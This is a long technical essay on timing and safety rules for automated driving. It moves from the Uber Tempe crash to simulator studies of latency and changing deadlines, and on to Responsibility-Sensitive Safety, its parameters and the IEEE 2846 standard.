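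Uncertainty is hard to define. Labels may flicker for harmless objects too, and a car that slowed for all of them would be hit from behind more often. A maker could also comply by smoothing the labels so they rarely changed, which would make the software look more certain without making it more accurate. If the lidar had classified Herzberg as a vehicle throughout, the duty to slow would never have applied. A better trigger might be whether the object could reach the car's path under any plausible label. That would cover a person crossing an open road, but beside a busy pavement the duty would apply almost all the time, so it would need different thresholds for different places.

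A rule for dark multi-lane roads could set a lower speed limit for automated cars. Uber had capped its tests in Tempe at 45 mph and did not restrict them by light. With the same software, however, even 25 mph might not have been slow enough to avoid hitting Herzberg. The system recognised the emergency only as she entered the car's lane, so it would still have had about 1.2 seconds, or 13 metres, and stopping within its braking limits would have taken about 16 metres. The car would have waited out its one-second delay and hit her at close to 25 mph, which is much more survivable than 39 mph.

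The rule could instead be a performance test, in which a dummy pushes a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road at night while the car approaches at 45 mph. Uber's system would very likely have failed, whatever the cause, and a regulator could have kept it off such roads until it passed. This looks like the surest option, provided somebody had thought of the test beforehand, and the scenario was not obscure. In a statement attached to the report, NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70 percent away from intersections. The rule would also need a test for false alarms, as the US automatic braking rule has, because otherwise a manufacturer could pass with a car that brakes for everything.

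NTSB recommended none of these rules. It acknowledged that a standard measure of an ADS's perception would be hard to devise, and instead asked NHTSA to require safety assessments from companies testing an ADS and to evaluate those assessments. After the crash, Pennsylvania adopted voluntary guidance that did vary with driving speed, calling for a second operator, or enhanced training for a single one, in tests above 25 mph. The guidance applied to the people in the car rather than the software.

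### Telling a bad setting from a defect

To stop a maker from passing off a defect as a trade-off, an investigator could ask what drawbacks the fix would have had. If avoiding this crash would have meant more false alarms or slower decisions elsewhere, the cause was a setting, and the investigator would then judge whether the maker set it badly. If the fix would have had almost no drawbacks, the cause was a defect.

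By this test, the one-second wait was a setting, and the lost history looks like a defect because remembering where an object has been takes hardly any time. Even the defect is not quite certain, since a new label sometimes means that the sensors have picked up a different object, and keeping the old history would then give a false path. It is even less clear how to classify the missing goal for jaywalkers. A car that expects every pedestrian to step into the road will brake for many who stay on the kerb, so Uber's engineers might have left the goal out to avoid false alarms, but the NTSB does not say whether they did this or simply overlooked it.

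Investigators could learn more by replaying the crash with one software change at a time. Uber ran a simulation for NTSB using software from September 2018. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began controlled braking more than four seconds before it. But that version combined several changes, including keeping the tracking history, allowing for jaywalking and removing the wait. The result shows that better software could have prevented the crash, but not which change mattered. The faults also interacted, because the wait would never have begun if the software had kept the history and predicted the crossing early enough for the car to brake within its limits.

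A replay of one crash cannot show how a fix would affect ordinary drives. NTSB gives no figure for how often the one-second wait had spared Uber's cars a needless emergency stop. Uber shortened the wait in stages before removing it, and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it had changed much else about the system and was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so those results are weak evidence on whether one second was too long at 45 mph in Tempe. An investigator would need false-alarm rates from before the crash, for several lengths of wait on similar roads, to judge that.

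Only the company is likely to have such data. The NTSB's vehicle automation group consisted of an NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff for self-driving cars and a Volvo director. Uber supplied both the data and the simulation. Federal law also bars NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, so a family suing over a similar crash would have to pay its own experts to repeat the analysis, and those experts would need access to the maker's software.

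## Experiments with delay and with changing deadlines

To judge whether one second was too long a wait in Tempe, an investigator would need results from many drives with different waits. Researchers can produce such results safely in a simulator. Some have added delays to driving software and counted the collisions. Others have built systems that keep adjusting their own deadlines to the situation, which is close to what a varying standard would require.

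### A sharp drop at 150 milliseconds

In May 2026, Qitao Weng and Heechul Yun of the University of Kansas published *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, a study of a neural network that drives using a single camera. The network passes small filters over each image, so its computing time grows with the number of pixels. At three-quarters of the full width and height, an image has 56 percent as many pixels, but small objects such as traffic lights become harder to recognise. Some layers also rely on statistics that change with the image size. Weng and Yun kept a separate set of these statistics for each size and shared everything else, so one network could switch sizes while driving.

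Weng and Yun tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on two routes in each of two simulated towns. The car drove each route once on empty streets, once in light traffic and once among 20 vehicles and about 27 pedestrians, which makes 12 runs per setting. To add a delay, they made the car hold its previous command for a set time before applying the new one.

With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 11 runs in each set of 12 and collided in at most three. Collisions rose sharply at 150 milliseconds. The network using full-size images still completed 11 runs but collided in seven. At 200 milliseconds, the car completed at most one run in 12 and collided in at least 10.

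This steep drop makes it easy to set a fixed limit. For this car, 100 milliseconds would be a reasonable maximum and 200 would be indefensible. But a second experiment by Weng and Yun shows what such a limit would get wrong. The car used small images by default, switched to full-size ones within 5 metres of a traffic light, and switched back once it was 15 metres away. Weng and Yun gave the software the positions of the lights, which a real car could get from a map. Full-size images added 50 milliseconds of delay.

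| Setting | Runs with a collision (of 12) | Lane crossings per run | Red lights run (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, 50 ms | 2 | 6.7 | 42 |
| Switching, 50 and 100 ms | 0 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Full-size images, 100 ms | 1 | 9.8 | 14 |
| Small images, 100 ms | 3 | 11.3 | 43 |
| Switching, 100 and 150 ms | 0 | 10.8 | 17 |
| Full-size images, 150 ms | 7 | 66.5 | 18 |

A limit of 100 milliseconds on delay would forbid the slower of the two switching systems, which never collided, but allow the network that always used small images, which collided in three runs and ran 43 red lights. With only 12 runs per setting, the difference between no collisions and three could be luck, though the difference between none and seven almost certainly isn't. A delay of 150 milliseconds was dangerous when it lasted the whole route but apparently tolerable when limited to a few metres around each traffic light.

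### Why the drop would move

The car probably collided more often because it was weaving. Lane crossings rose from about 10 per run to more than 60, though very unevenly between runs. The car steered by an old image, corrected too late, and then had to correct the correction. By the stopping-distance formula, another 50 milliseconds at 36 km/h adds only half a metre, which is hardly enough to raise the number of runs with a collision from one to seven. Weng and Yun had also lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay, so at 150 milliseconds the car got fewer than seven new commands a second instead of 20.

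If so, better engineering could change where the drop occurs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Planning*, tested a different driving network on 52 difficult simulated routes. They added a delay of 0.1 seconds and had the network process new sensor data as rarely as five times a second. When the car held each command until the next update, its driving performance collapsed. They then let a small control module keep running between updates, shifting the planned route to match the car's current position and accounting for its current speed. With that change, the same network drove about as well at five updates a second as at higher rates.

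This remedy is limited because the module tracks only the car's own movement. If a pedestrian steps out just after an update, the software cannot react until the next one. A single latency figure therefore combines how often the car corrects its steering with how soon it can detect something new, and a standard might want to limit the two separately.

The drop also depends on driving speed and on the task. Strobel, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate, Low-Latency Visual Perception for Autonomous Racing*, calculated that their driverless racing car could take up to 350 milliseconds from view to action and still make a safe emergency stop from 25 m/s (90 km/h). That is more than twice the delay at which the Kansas car began to crash, but the racing car was on a track marked out by cones. In *DrivingBench*, the AI model Astra took almost five seconds per command and still drove the test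 car round a 127-metre cone course on its second attempt, in a car park and with a top speed of 3.5 m/s. The three other models never finished. These results show little about ordinary traffic, but together with the Kansas figures they suggest that a delay limit in milliseconds means little unless it comes with a driving speed and a task.

### Scoring a detector against the present

Driving tests are slow even in simulation, so some researchers have looked for ways to penalize a detector's delay without driving. In 2020, Li, Wang and Ramanan proposed streaming perception, which compares a detector's output with the world as it is when the output arrives, rather than with the image the detector received, as ordinary tests do. If a car crosses the road at 15 m/s and the detector takes 200 milliseconds, the reported position is three metres out of date, even if it fits the original image perfectly.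 The method scores the latest available output at every moment, so a slow detector is scored on the same output for longer.

Tanaka and colleagues scored their lidar detectors in much the same way in 2025. Weng and Yun mention two other detectors from 2025 that can adapt to a deadline: MURAL, which changes the resolution of lidar detection to meet a deadline for each frame, and AnytimeYOLO, which can stop early and return what it has found so far. They point out that researchers have judged such detectors by perception scores, not by how a car drives with them. This matters for a safety standard because a detection score doesn't measure whether the car still had room to stop.

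### Deadlines that follow the situation

In *D3*, Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2022) went further and built a complete driving system around changing deadlines. They first cut 12 recorded drives into two-second pieces and looked for the detector with the best accuracy on each piece, after adjusting for running time. The best detector kept changing, both between drives and within a single drive.

In their system, a component called the deadline policy uses information such as driving speed and the distance to obstacles to work out how long the car can take from sensor reading to command. It then divides that time among the detector, the tracker, the planner and the other parts, using earlier measurements of how long each usually takes.

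Each part is designed to give the best answer it can within its share of the time. The detector picks the most accurate model that normally finishes in time. In the tests, its fastest model took 20 milliseconds and had an accuracy score of 39.6, while its slowest took 262 milliseconds and scored 51.7. The planner produces a rough path first and refines it until time runs out. A part can also run a fast model and a slow one side by side and use the slow model's answer only if it arrives in time.

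Sometimes a part still misses its deadline, for example because unusually many people are in view. The system then releases a quick substitute, such as the previous plan adjusted for the car's new position, so the later parts don't have to wait. The slow calculation can continue in the background and improve the next answer. After several misses, or if the deadline policy itself is late, the car can switch to a simple backup manoeuvre such as braking or pulling over.

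To test all this, Gog and colleagues wrote a fairly simple policy. It estimated where the car would come to rest if it had to stop, allowing time for eight sensor readings and the current computing time. It then adjusted the deadline according to how close the car would be to other road users at that point. They compared this with other ways of running the same software over 50 km of deliberately difficult driving in CARLA:

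| How the software ran | Collisions in 50 km |
|---|---|
| Each part at fixed intervals, long enough for its slowest case | 78 |
| Each part whenever its inputs arrived, with no deadline | 36 |
| Best of five fixed deadlines (125 to 500 ms) | 34 |
| Changing deadline | 25 |

The paper's headline figure is a 68 percent reduction in collisions, but that is relative to the first row. There were 34 collisions with the best fixed deadline and 25 with the varying one, a reduction of 26 percent. If collisions happen more or less independently, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. However, the researchers picked the best of the five fixed deadlines after seeing how all five did on this drive, which favors the fixed rule. According to sysartifacts' *D3*, a record of checks on the software behind the paper, evaluators reproduced the results on a machine the researchers provided. That makes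 a mistake in the experiment less likely but does not reduce the role of chance.

Two staged scenes give clearer evidence. In the first, a person steps out from behind a truck into the car's lane, about 20 metres ahead, and the car has to swerve. In the second, the car has to stop behind a traffic jam in which another vehicle partly hides a motorcycle. The table gives the speed at which the car hit the person or the traffic. Zero means it avoided a collision.

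| Deadline | Person behind truck, car at 12 m/s | Traffic jam, car at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 5.2 m/s | 9.5 m/s |
| 200 ms | 0 | 7.7 m/s |
| 250 ms | 4.3 m/s | 6.1 m/s |
| 400 ms | 6.6 m/s | 0 |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m/s | 0 |
| Changing | 0 | 0 |

No fixed deadline works in both scenes. The person behind the truck requires a quick answer, but not the quickest, because the fastest detector recognised the person only 12 metres away. The motorcycle requires a careful look from a distance. (Changing the deadline has its limits too. At 13 m/s, every setting hit the person.)

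The traffic jam also shows a weakness in the simple calculation of time to spare, which treats the distance to the hazard as given, although in practice it depends on the detector. With a replica of a pedestrian and a real car, Gog and colleagues found that a slow, accurate detector recognised the pedestrian at 72 metres and a faster one only at 40. At 17 m/s the car needs 43 metres to stop with the faster detector, so it would hit the pedestrian. Their figures imply that with the slower detector, which takes half a second longer, the car needs about 52 metres, well within the 72 available.

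They add that at 7 m/s, with a pedestrian 12 metres away, the car must use the faster detector. By their own numbers, the slower detector would also be enough, since the car would stop in 11.14 metres, although that leaves less than a metre between the car and the pedestrian.

### A frame rate for each camera

Besides changing the detector, a car with a dozen cameras can save time by processing images from some of them less often. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) uses the time the car has to spare to calculate a minimum frame rate for each camera. The method predicts where every road user in a camera's view will go and assumes that the car will brake hard if it has to. For each road user, it starts with a latency of one second and shortens it step by step until the car could avoid a collision with some margin. The road user that requires the shortest latency determines the camera's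 frame rate.

The method also allows for the frames that a tracker needs to confirm a new object. If l is the latency per frame, l₀ the system's current latency, and K the number of frames needed for confirmation, then

reaction time = l + K × (l − l₀)

The researchers set K to 5. For a camera running at 30 frames a second, l₀ is 0.033 seconds. On the crowded street in the earlier stopping-distance example, the car had about 0.6 seconds to spare, so the reaction time fits if l is about 0.13 seconds, or roughly eight frames a second. On the open country road, with 4.4 seconds to spare, little more than one frame a second would be enough. These figures leave out the researchers' safety margins.

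Hsiao and colleagues, most of whom worked at the chip maker NVIDIA, tested the method with the company's driving software in nine simulated scenes on a three-lane road. For each scene they found the lowest frame rate at which the car did not crash, and the method's estimate was always higher. Even so, the car never needed more than 36 percent of the frames that three cameras deliver at 30 frames a second.

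The minimum frame rate the car needed depended on the scene as well as the driving speed. When the car followed another at 70 mph (113 km/h) and the one in front braked to a standstill 50 metres ahead, less than one frame a second was enough. When a car ahead swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary obstacle, the car behind needed at least two frames a second at 20 mph and six at 40 mph.

However, the method considers only road users that the system has already detected, which is a serious gap. The researchers left hidden road users to future work. If no road users are in a camera's view, the method allows a full second per frame. It could therefore permit the slowest rate on the approach to a blind bend, where something might appear at short range.

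### What a test fleet recorded

Evidence from real roads is scarcer. For *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues recorded over 200 hours and 2,000 miles of driving by test vehicles from Pony.ai, a driverless-car company where several of the researchers worked. They logged the computing time for every sensor frame, the driving speed and the positions of obstacles.

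Perception took 74 percent of the response time, and most of that was lidar processing, which was slowest when obstacles were close and densely packed. A busy street therefore leaves the car less time to respond and also slows its computation. The lidar produced a new frame every 100 milliseconds. When processing took longer than that, it delayed later frames too, and the total response time rose more steeply.

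In one near miss, a white SUV crossed a junction at high speed as the test car was about to enter it. The software recognised the SUV within one lidar frame and the car braked hard. The researchers believe that a slightly longer delay would have caused a collision. Such a moment hardly affects the average response time over months of driving, and the maximum does not show whether the slowest response came in an empty street or in front of an SUV.

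They therefore proposed a "safety score" for each frame, derived from a formal model of safe driving in which response time is one of the parameters. If t is the response time and θ the time available in that situation, the score is

σ × [α(θ² − t²) + β(θ − t)]

when t is less than θ. When t is longer, a larger weight, η, replaces σ. The values of α and β depend on the driving speeds and accelerations of the two vehicles. In the researchers' experience η should be about twice σ, because most emergencies happened when the response came too late, and being even earlier than necessary helped little.

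When the researchers used the score to decide which computations should run on which processor, the arrangement with the best score differed from those with the lowest average, near-worst or maximum latency. The choice of measure therefore matters, but this result does not show that the score is the right one. The researchers say that the score agreed with the probability of collisions in their own simulator. A regulator could not adopt it as it stands, because the developers choose the weights and the score has no threshold between safe and unsafe. But a car could log the comparison of t with θ for each frame, and an inspector could read the log.

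### The category or the moment

Each of these systems responds to the current situation rather than to a category such as "urban" or "motorway", and researchers disagree about which category needs the quicker decision. Cooper and Levy would have the car decide quickly on a city street and more slowly on a country road. Gog and colleagues write that a crowded urban street can tolerate longer computation than a swerve round an obstacle on a freeway. Weng and Yun allowed extra time at junctions, because traffic lights are small and cars usually drive faster between junctions than through them. All three views can be right because they concern different situations.

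Suppose a car approaches a blind bend on a country road at 70 km/h, can see only 40 metres ahead, and brakes firmly at 5 m/s². It must start braking within about 0.1 seconds to avoid hitting something standing just beyond the edge of its view. On a wide city avenue at 50 km/h, with 80 metres of clear road ahead and the same braking, it has 4.4 seconds. A rule that gave "rural" roads the longer deadline would therefore set the wrong deadline for both roads.

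A narrower category such as "city junction" is not much safer either. *LAVQA* (2025), a study of cars that can call on a human for help, measured how long latency delayed the detection of danger in three manoeuvres. With 100 milliseconds of latency, the first warning came 0.12 seconds late when merging, 0.18 when turning right and 0.22 when turning left. At 300 milliseconds or more, the system failed to recognise a high risk before the collision in the right turn, but in the merge it still recognised one in time at 400 milliseconds.

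Categories still have advantages. An inspector can look up the type of road on a map, and the car doesn't have to recognise anything to know which rule applies. A deadline that changes from moment to moment depends on how well the car understands its surroundings. In Tempe, Uber's software did not predict until very late that Elaine Herzberg would be in the car's way, so a deadline calculated from its predictions would probably have stayed long until then. Hsiao and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they ran their method inside the driving software. The method's estimates differed from those based on the other vehicles' true movements, mainly because the software had predicted different movements.

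The ODD has a similar weakness as a basis for deadlines. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, observe that developers often define the ODD incompletely, so the data they collected is its only real description. Without a precise description of the driving conditions, a maker can hardly specify exact timing for them.

A rule could use a published formula to set the deadline from both current conditions and the category of driving environment. The current conditions would be driving speed, the length of visible road and the grip of the tyres. The category would determine what the car must assume about things it can't see, for example that a child may step out between parked cars on a residential street, or that a stationary car may stand just round a bend. Such a rule would close the gap in Zhuyi, and it would not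 depend entirely on the car's own predictions, although the car would still have to measure how far it can see. A regulator would have to choose the assumptions carefully. If an automated car had to assume that a child might run out from behind any parked car at any instant, it could barely move down some streets.

### Certifying software whose timing changes

Engineers traditionally certify time-critical software by showing that every calculation meets its deadline even in the worst case. This method is a poor fit for driving. In data from Baidu's driving system, Gog and colleagues found that the slowest one percent of perception runs took at least 3.3 times the average. A maker that planned for the slowest case would leave its computer idle most of the time, when it could be running a more accurate detector.

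One compromise is to let the timing change in a few fixed steps. *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates a deadline from driving speed and divides the possible deadlines into a small number of modes. Each mode guarantees the shortest deadline in its range. An inspector could check each mode separately, much as for a system with a fixed deadline, but would also have to check the switches between modes. Five modes allow 20 possible switches. Gog and colleagues consider this kind of analysis too time-consuming. *Multi-Deadline DAG Scheduling Model for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) handles several deadlines at once but does not address switches, because it keeps each deadline fixed during its simulation.

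When an answer is late while the car is driving, D3 can send out a substitute, such as an old plan. On a 50 km simulated drive, the system missed 0.6 percent of its overall deadlines without substitutes and none with them. A regulator should be wary of that perfect record, because a car that always used old plans would meet every deadline but soon crash. The log would have to record how often the car relied on a substitute and how old the information behind it was.

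A small supervisor may be easier to certify than the whole system. Zhuyi's designers estimate that its calculation takes at most about two milliseconds on a suitable processor, and the calculation is simple enough for an inspector to follow. Zhuyi can raise an alarm when a camera's frame rate falls too low, and the car can then process more frames or switch to a backup system. But the supervisor gets its information about the road from the same perception software as the rest of the system. Cheng and colleagues point out that a car on the road has no correct answer to compare its perception with, so any check has to be indirect, such as comparing two sensors or looking for objects that vanish between frames.

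Nearly all the collision counts come from simulation. Weng and Yun kept each added delay constant, whereas real delays fluctuate. They list fluctuating delays, timing on real hardware and tests with a real vehicle as open problems. Wang and colleagues have not yet moved their system to a real car. Small or distant objects may also be easier or harder to recognise in simulated camera images than on the road, which would change the benefit of waiting.

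Experimenters could check a simulator directly by running the same car in the simulator and on a closed track, with the same dummy and the same added delays, to see whether collisions begin at the same delay. The Kansas car went from one run with a collision to seven when the delay rose from 100 to 150 milliseconds, a change large enough to detect in a few dozen runs per setting. If the simulator and track results agreed at several driving speeds, a regulator would have some reason to trust the simulator for cases too dangerous to stage. But agreement on a dry track would not show that the simulator is accurate in fog, where it must also reproduce the fog's effect on each sensor.

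## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: one formula, different settings

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of careful driving from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, includes a formula whose settings can change with the road. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, offered RSS to regulators and the industry as a common definition of safe decisions.

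They argued that test driving could never prove such safety. American drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving. To show that an ADS was a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive roughly 30 billion miles, and then start again after any change to the planning software. RSS instead defines what a careful driver may assume about other people, with a proof that a car acting on those assumptions will not cause a crash. It is modeled on the legal duty of care, which requires reasonable caution but not readiness for everything that could physically happen.

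RSS has five rules. A car must not hit the car ahead or cut in recklessly. It must give way if someone else wrongly takes its right of way, and take care where its view is limited. It must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The rule against hitting the car ahead has the simplest mathematics.

### The safe following distance

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
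| v_r, v_f | Driving speeds of the rear and front cars | 14 or 30 m/s, the same for both |
| ρ | Response time: the longest the rear car may take before it starts braking | 0.5 or 1.0 s |
| a | The hardest the rear car may accelerate during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b_min | The weakest braking the rear car may then apply | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | The hardest braking the rear car must allow for in the front car | 8 m/s² |

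Suppose the front car brakes at b_max. It travels v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates the whole time. It covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a driving speed of v_r + ρ·a. Braking at b_min, it needs another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) to stop. The gap between the cars has to make up the difference:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

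If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. If the obstacle is stationary and the car does not accelerate, the formula becomes the stopping-distance formula used earlier, with ρ as the latency.

For ρ seconds after the gap falls below d, the rear car may still accelerate, but at no more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The core of the proof is that a car that always does this moves from one safe moment to the next with no collision in between. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max or rolls backwards.

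It also compares only the places where the two cars stop. That is enough when the front car brakes harder than the rear one, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or once both have stopped. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that a rear car with better brakes could run into the front car partway through, even though its calculated stopping point lay safely behind. They added a second formula for such cases. (Intel paid for the research, and Weast worked there.)

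### What half a second costs

The next table gives the safe distance on a dry road, on a slippery road where both cars brake half as hard, and on a slippery road where only the rear car does.

| Road | 14 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s | 14 m/s, ρ = 1.0 s | 30 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s | 30 m/s, ρ = 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (b_min 4, b_max 8) | 25 m | 39 m | 83 m | 111 m |
| Slippery for both (2 and 4) | 43 m | 63 m | 151 m | 191 m |
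| Slippery for the rear car only (2 and 8) | 55 m | 76 m | 207 m | 248 m |

On the dry road, an extra half-second of response time adds 14 metres at town speed and 28 at motorway speed. A car at 30 m/s covers only 15 metres in half a second. Most of the other 13 metres come from the assumption that the car accelerates during the response time, so it starts braking at 33 m/s instead of 31.5 and needs 12 more metres to stop.

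RSS therefore allows a maker to give the car a full second to study the scene, as long as the car keeps the longer gap. On a slippery road, the same half-second adds 40 metres to the gap at 30 m/s, so deciding quickly matters more when rain or snow may also be making the sensors less reliable.

The formula can also give the longest response time that a particular gap allows, much as Hsiao and colleagues calculated a tolerable latency for each camera. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 100 metres behind another, has about 0.8 seconds to respond on the dry road. Where the road is slippery for both cars, the braking terms alone come to 112.5 metres, so no response time is short enough and the car has to drop back or slow down.

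### Small domains with their own settings

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that regulation should fix the settings, and that these could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. They did not work out how a car would switch between them. Koopman and colleagues tried to, starting with a table of safe distances for cars travelling at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. The distance was about 40 metres when both cars could brake well, and about 695 metres when the rear car was on ice and the front car was on a good surface. A single setting that covered both cases would keep cars about 695 metres apart even on a warm summer day.

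Their solution was to divide the ODD into many "micro-ODDs", each with its own limits on conditions such as friction, slope and speed. One might cover flat, dry, divided highways at 54 to 56 mph, and another might cover any icy hill. Engineers would prove the car safe within each micro-ODD, assuming the worst values it allows, and could stage that worst case on a test track. A manufacturer could start with a few broad, cautious micro-ODDs, perhaps with speed capped at 20 km/h, and add more permissive ones as it gathered evidence.

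This moves the uncertainty into the choice of micro-ODD. A car 40 metres behind another cannot open the gap to 695 metres when it reaches the ice, so it has to switch settings beforehand. Koopman and colleagues suggest slowing down before a bridge in near-freezing weather, or expecting a child when a ball rolls into the street. The car might also test its brakes now and then to check the grip. To decide how likely ice must be before the car switches, they propose using probabilities that the car updates as evidence comes in, but they leave the mathematics for later work.

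### IEEE 2846, a standard without numbers

RSS also became the starting point for an international standard. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) set up a working group, led by Intel's Jack Weast, to develop it. According to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*, the group aimed to create a model that local authorities could adjust to their region.

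The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must take into account. An overview by the working group, IEEE (2022), describes seven basic scenarios, including following another vehicle, meeting a pedestrian who is crossing, and approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each scenario, the standard lists the kinds of movement for which the car must assume a limit. For example, it must assume a maximum braking rate for a vehicle it is following, and a maximum walking or running speed and a maximum response time for a pedestrian.

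IEEE 2846 gives the limits as symbols, without values. They have to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and having a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. It sets no threshold for that rate and no pass mark for any scenario, so two makers could both follow it and their cars could drive very differently on the same street.

The working group's review of 30 technical documents shows how much room that leaves. In one document, pedestrians in a crosswalk averaged 1.5 m/s. Another gave a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers, and the highest figure for a running jaywalker was 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. Someone three metres from the car's path would reach it in 2 seconds at the first speed, 0.65 at the second and 0.24 at the third, so the choice of speed largely determines how quickly the car has to respond.

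The 2022 edition is still active, according to IEEE (2022), with an amendment, 2846a, that adds lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft of the amendment was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. A companion document, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, describes ways to find and check values for a given scenario (IEEE, 2025). It is guidance, so whoever applies it still chooses the values.

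### Fitting the settings to real traffic

Intel had to choose parameter values when it released RSS as open-source software. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* presents them as suggestions, open to discussion and regulation. The response time is one second for the automated car and two seconds for all other vehicles, since the car cannot detect which of them have human drivers. Acceleration is 3.5 m/s². The braking values of 4 and 8 m/s² come from a rule of thumb in German driving schools.

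The sideways settings tightly constrain each other. In a three-metre lane, a car two metres wide has half a metre free on each side. If RSS assumed that cars could accelerate strongly sideways during a two-second response time, two cars could never pass in neighbouring lanes. If the limits on sideways acceleration and braking were equal, they would have to be below 0.1 m/s², and changing lanes would take almost eight seconds. Intel chose 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking, which uses up exactly the half metre.

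*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applied RSS to highD, a collection of vehicle movements that drones recorded above German motorways. It used a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s² and braking of 6 and 8 m/s². The researchers chose 6 m/s² so that the following distance would roughly match the German "half the speedometer" rule, which recommends 50 metres at 100 km/h. At that speed, their settings give 48 metres and Intel's give 104, although both sets follow German custom and the formula and road are the same.

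Other researchers have based the settings on how people drive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) calibrated RSS using 200 events in Shanghai in which another vehicle cut in and came within three seconds of a collision. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) fitted the settings to both ordinary driving and dangerous moments in Los Angeles, to avoid relying on large numbers of crashes. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, followed the method in IEEE 2846 to derive numerical limits for other road users' behavior from recorded traffic.

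The most informative results come from *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took 6,146 cases of one vehicle following another on Shanghai freeways, including 223 near crashes, and replaced the human driver with two automatic controllers that obeyed RSS. RSS made at least 80 percent of the near crashes less severe. But the original formula kept cars too far apart, so the researchers replaced its assumption that the rear car might be accelerating as hard as possible with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier. Average speeds rose and the gaps shrank. With one of the controllers, the shortest time to collision in most near crashes still averaged 4.08 seconds, compared with 1.65 seconds for the human drivers.

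Intel had considered a similar change and decided against it for two reasons. A car may speed up unintentionally, for example on a downhill slope, and if RSS became law, the required gap would apply regardless of the car's planned movements. The Shanghai results suggest that the drawbacks of the worst-case assumption outweigh its benefits on freeways, but 223 near crashes in one city are not enough evidence to conclude the same for steep roads.

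*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting traffic movements, has separate settings for motorways and cities, and estimates how hard each nearby vehicle can brake from its recent movements. This lets it adapt quickly to the place and the weather, but if a vehicle has only braked gently in the past few seconds, its movements give very little information about how hard it can brake.

Few of these results would transfer directly into a rule for different environments. They cover particular cities, roads or manoeuvres, and they base the correct value on different things, such as a driving-school rule, recorded near misses or ordinary behaviour. In 2022 *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the model's logic, still listed versions for urban, rural and highway traffic, and for different countries and driving cultures, as future work.

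### Perception outside the formula

RSS assumes that the positions and speeds it is given for other road users are correct. If the sensors miss a stopped lorry, the car can drive into it without violating the formula. A check that relied on wrong predictions, like those of Uber's software in Tempe, would fail in the same way. IEEE 2846 has the same limit, since IEEE's *WG* page for the standard places errors of perception and prediction outside its scope.

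Mobileye replies that the two kinds of failure need different treatment. Either a car is ahead or it isn't, so a company can count perception errors and a regulator can set an acceptable average time between them. RSS is for matters of judgement, such as whether to yield at a junction. To keep perception errors rare, Mobileye runs a camera system alongside a separate lidar and radar system, hoping that both will seldom miss the same object.

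The separation makes sense for finding out what went wrong after a crash, but it works less well for the trade-off between accuracy and speed, because response time affects both halves. Mobileye says that fewer perception mistakes always make a car better as well as safer, but the delay from collecting extra lidar frames can outweigh the gain. In RSS, an extra half-second of response time increases the required safe distance, but the formula doesn't account for the five extra lidar frames the car could collect in that time. A regulator who set ρ from the formula alone would always prefer the smallest value the hardware could reach. Finding the best value also requires the rates of misses and false alarms at each response time in each environment.

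### Room for other traffic

Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) report that RSS leads to long following distances, which make traffic less efficient. The effect can be estimated by assuming that every car is five metres long, drives at 30 m/s and keeps exactly the dry-road distance. One lane then carries about 1,220 cars an hour with a response time of half a second, and about 930 with a full second. Under the half-the-speedometer rule it would carry about 1,830. Human drivers would probably also move into the long gaps, and the automated car would have to drop back each time.

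Mobileye accepts that too much caution is a fault, and the settings exist to keep a car from crawling past every row of parked cars. *Vision Zero*, a follow-up paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), proposed a version for human-driven cars that brakes early and increases the force gradually. Conventional emergency braking acts late and hard, so makers tune it to avoid nearly all false alarms and accept that it will miss more hazards. A false alarm matters less if the car only slows gently, so the maker can set the detector to miss fewer real hazards.

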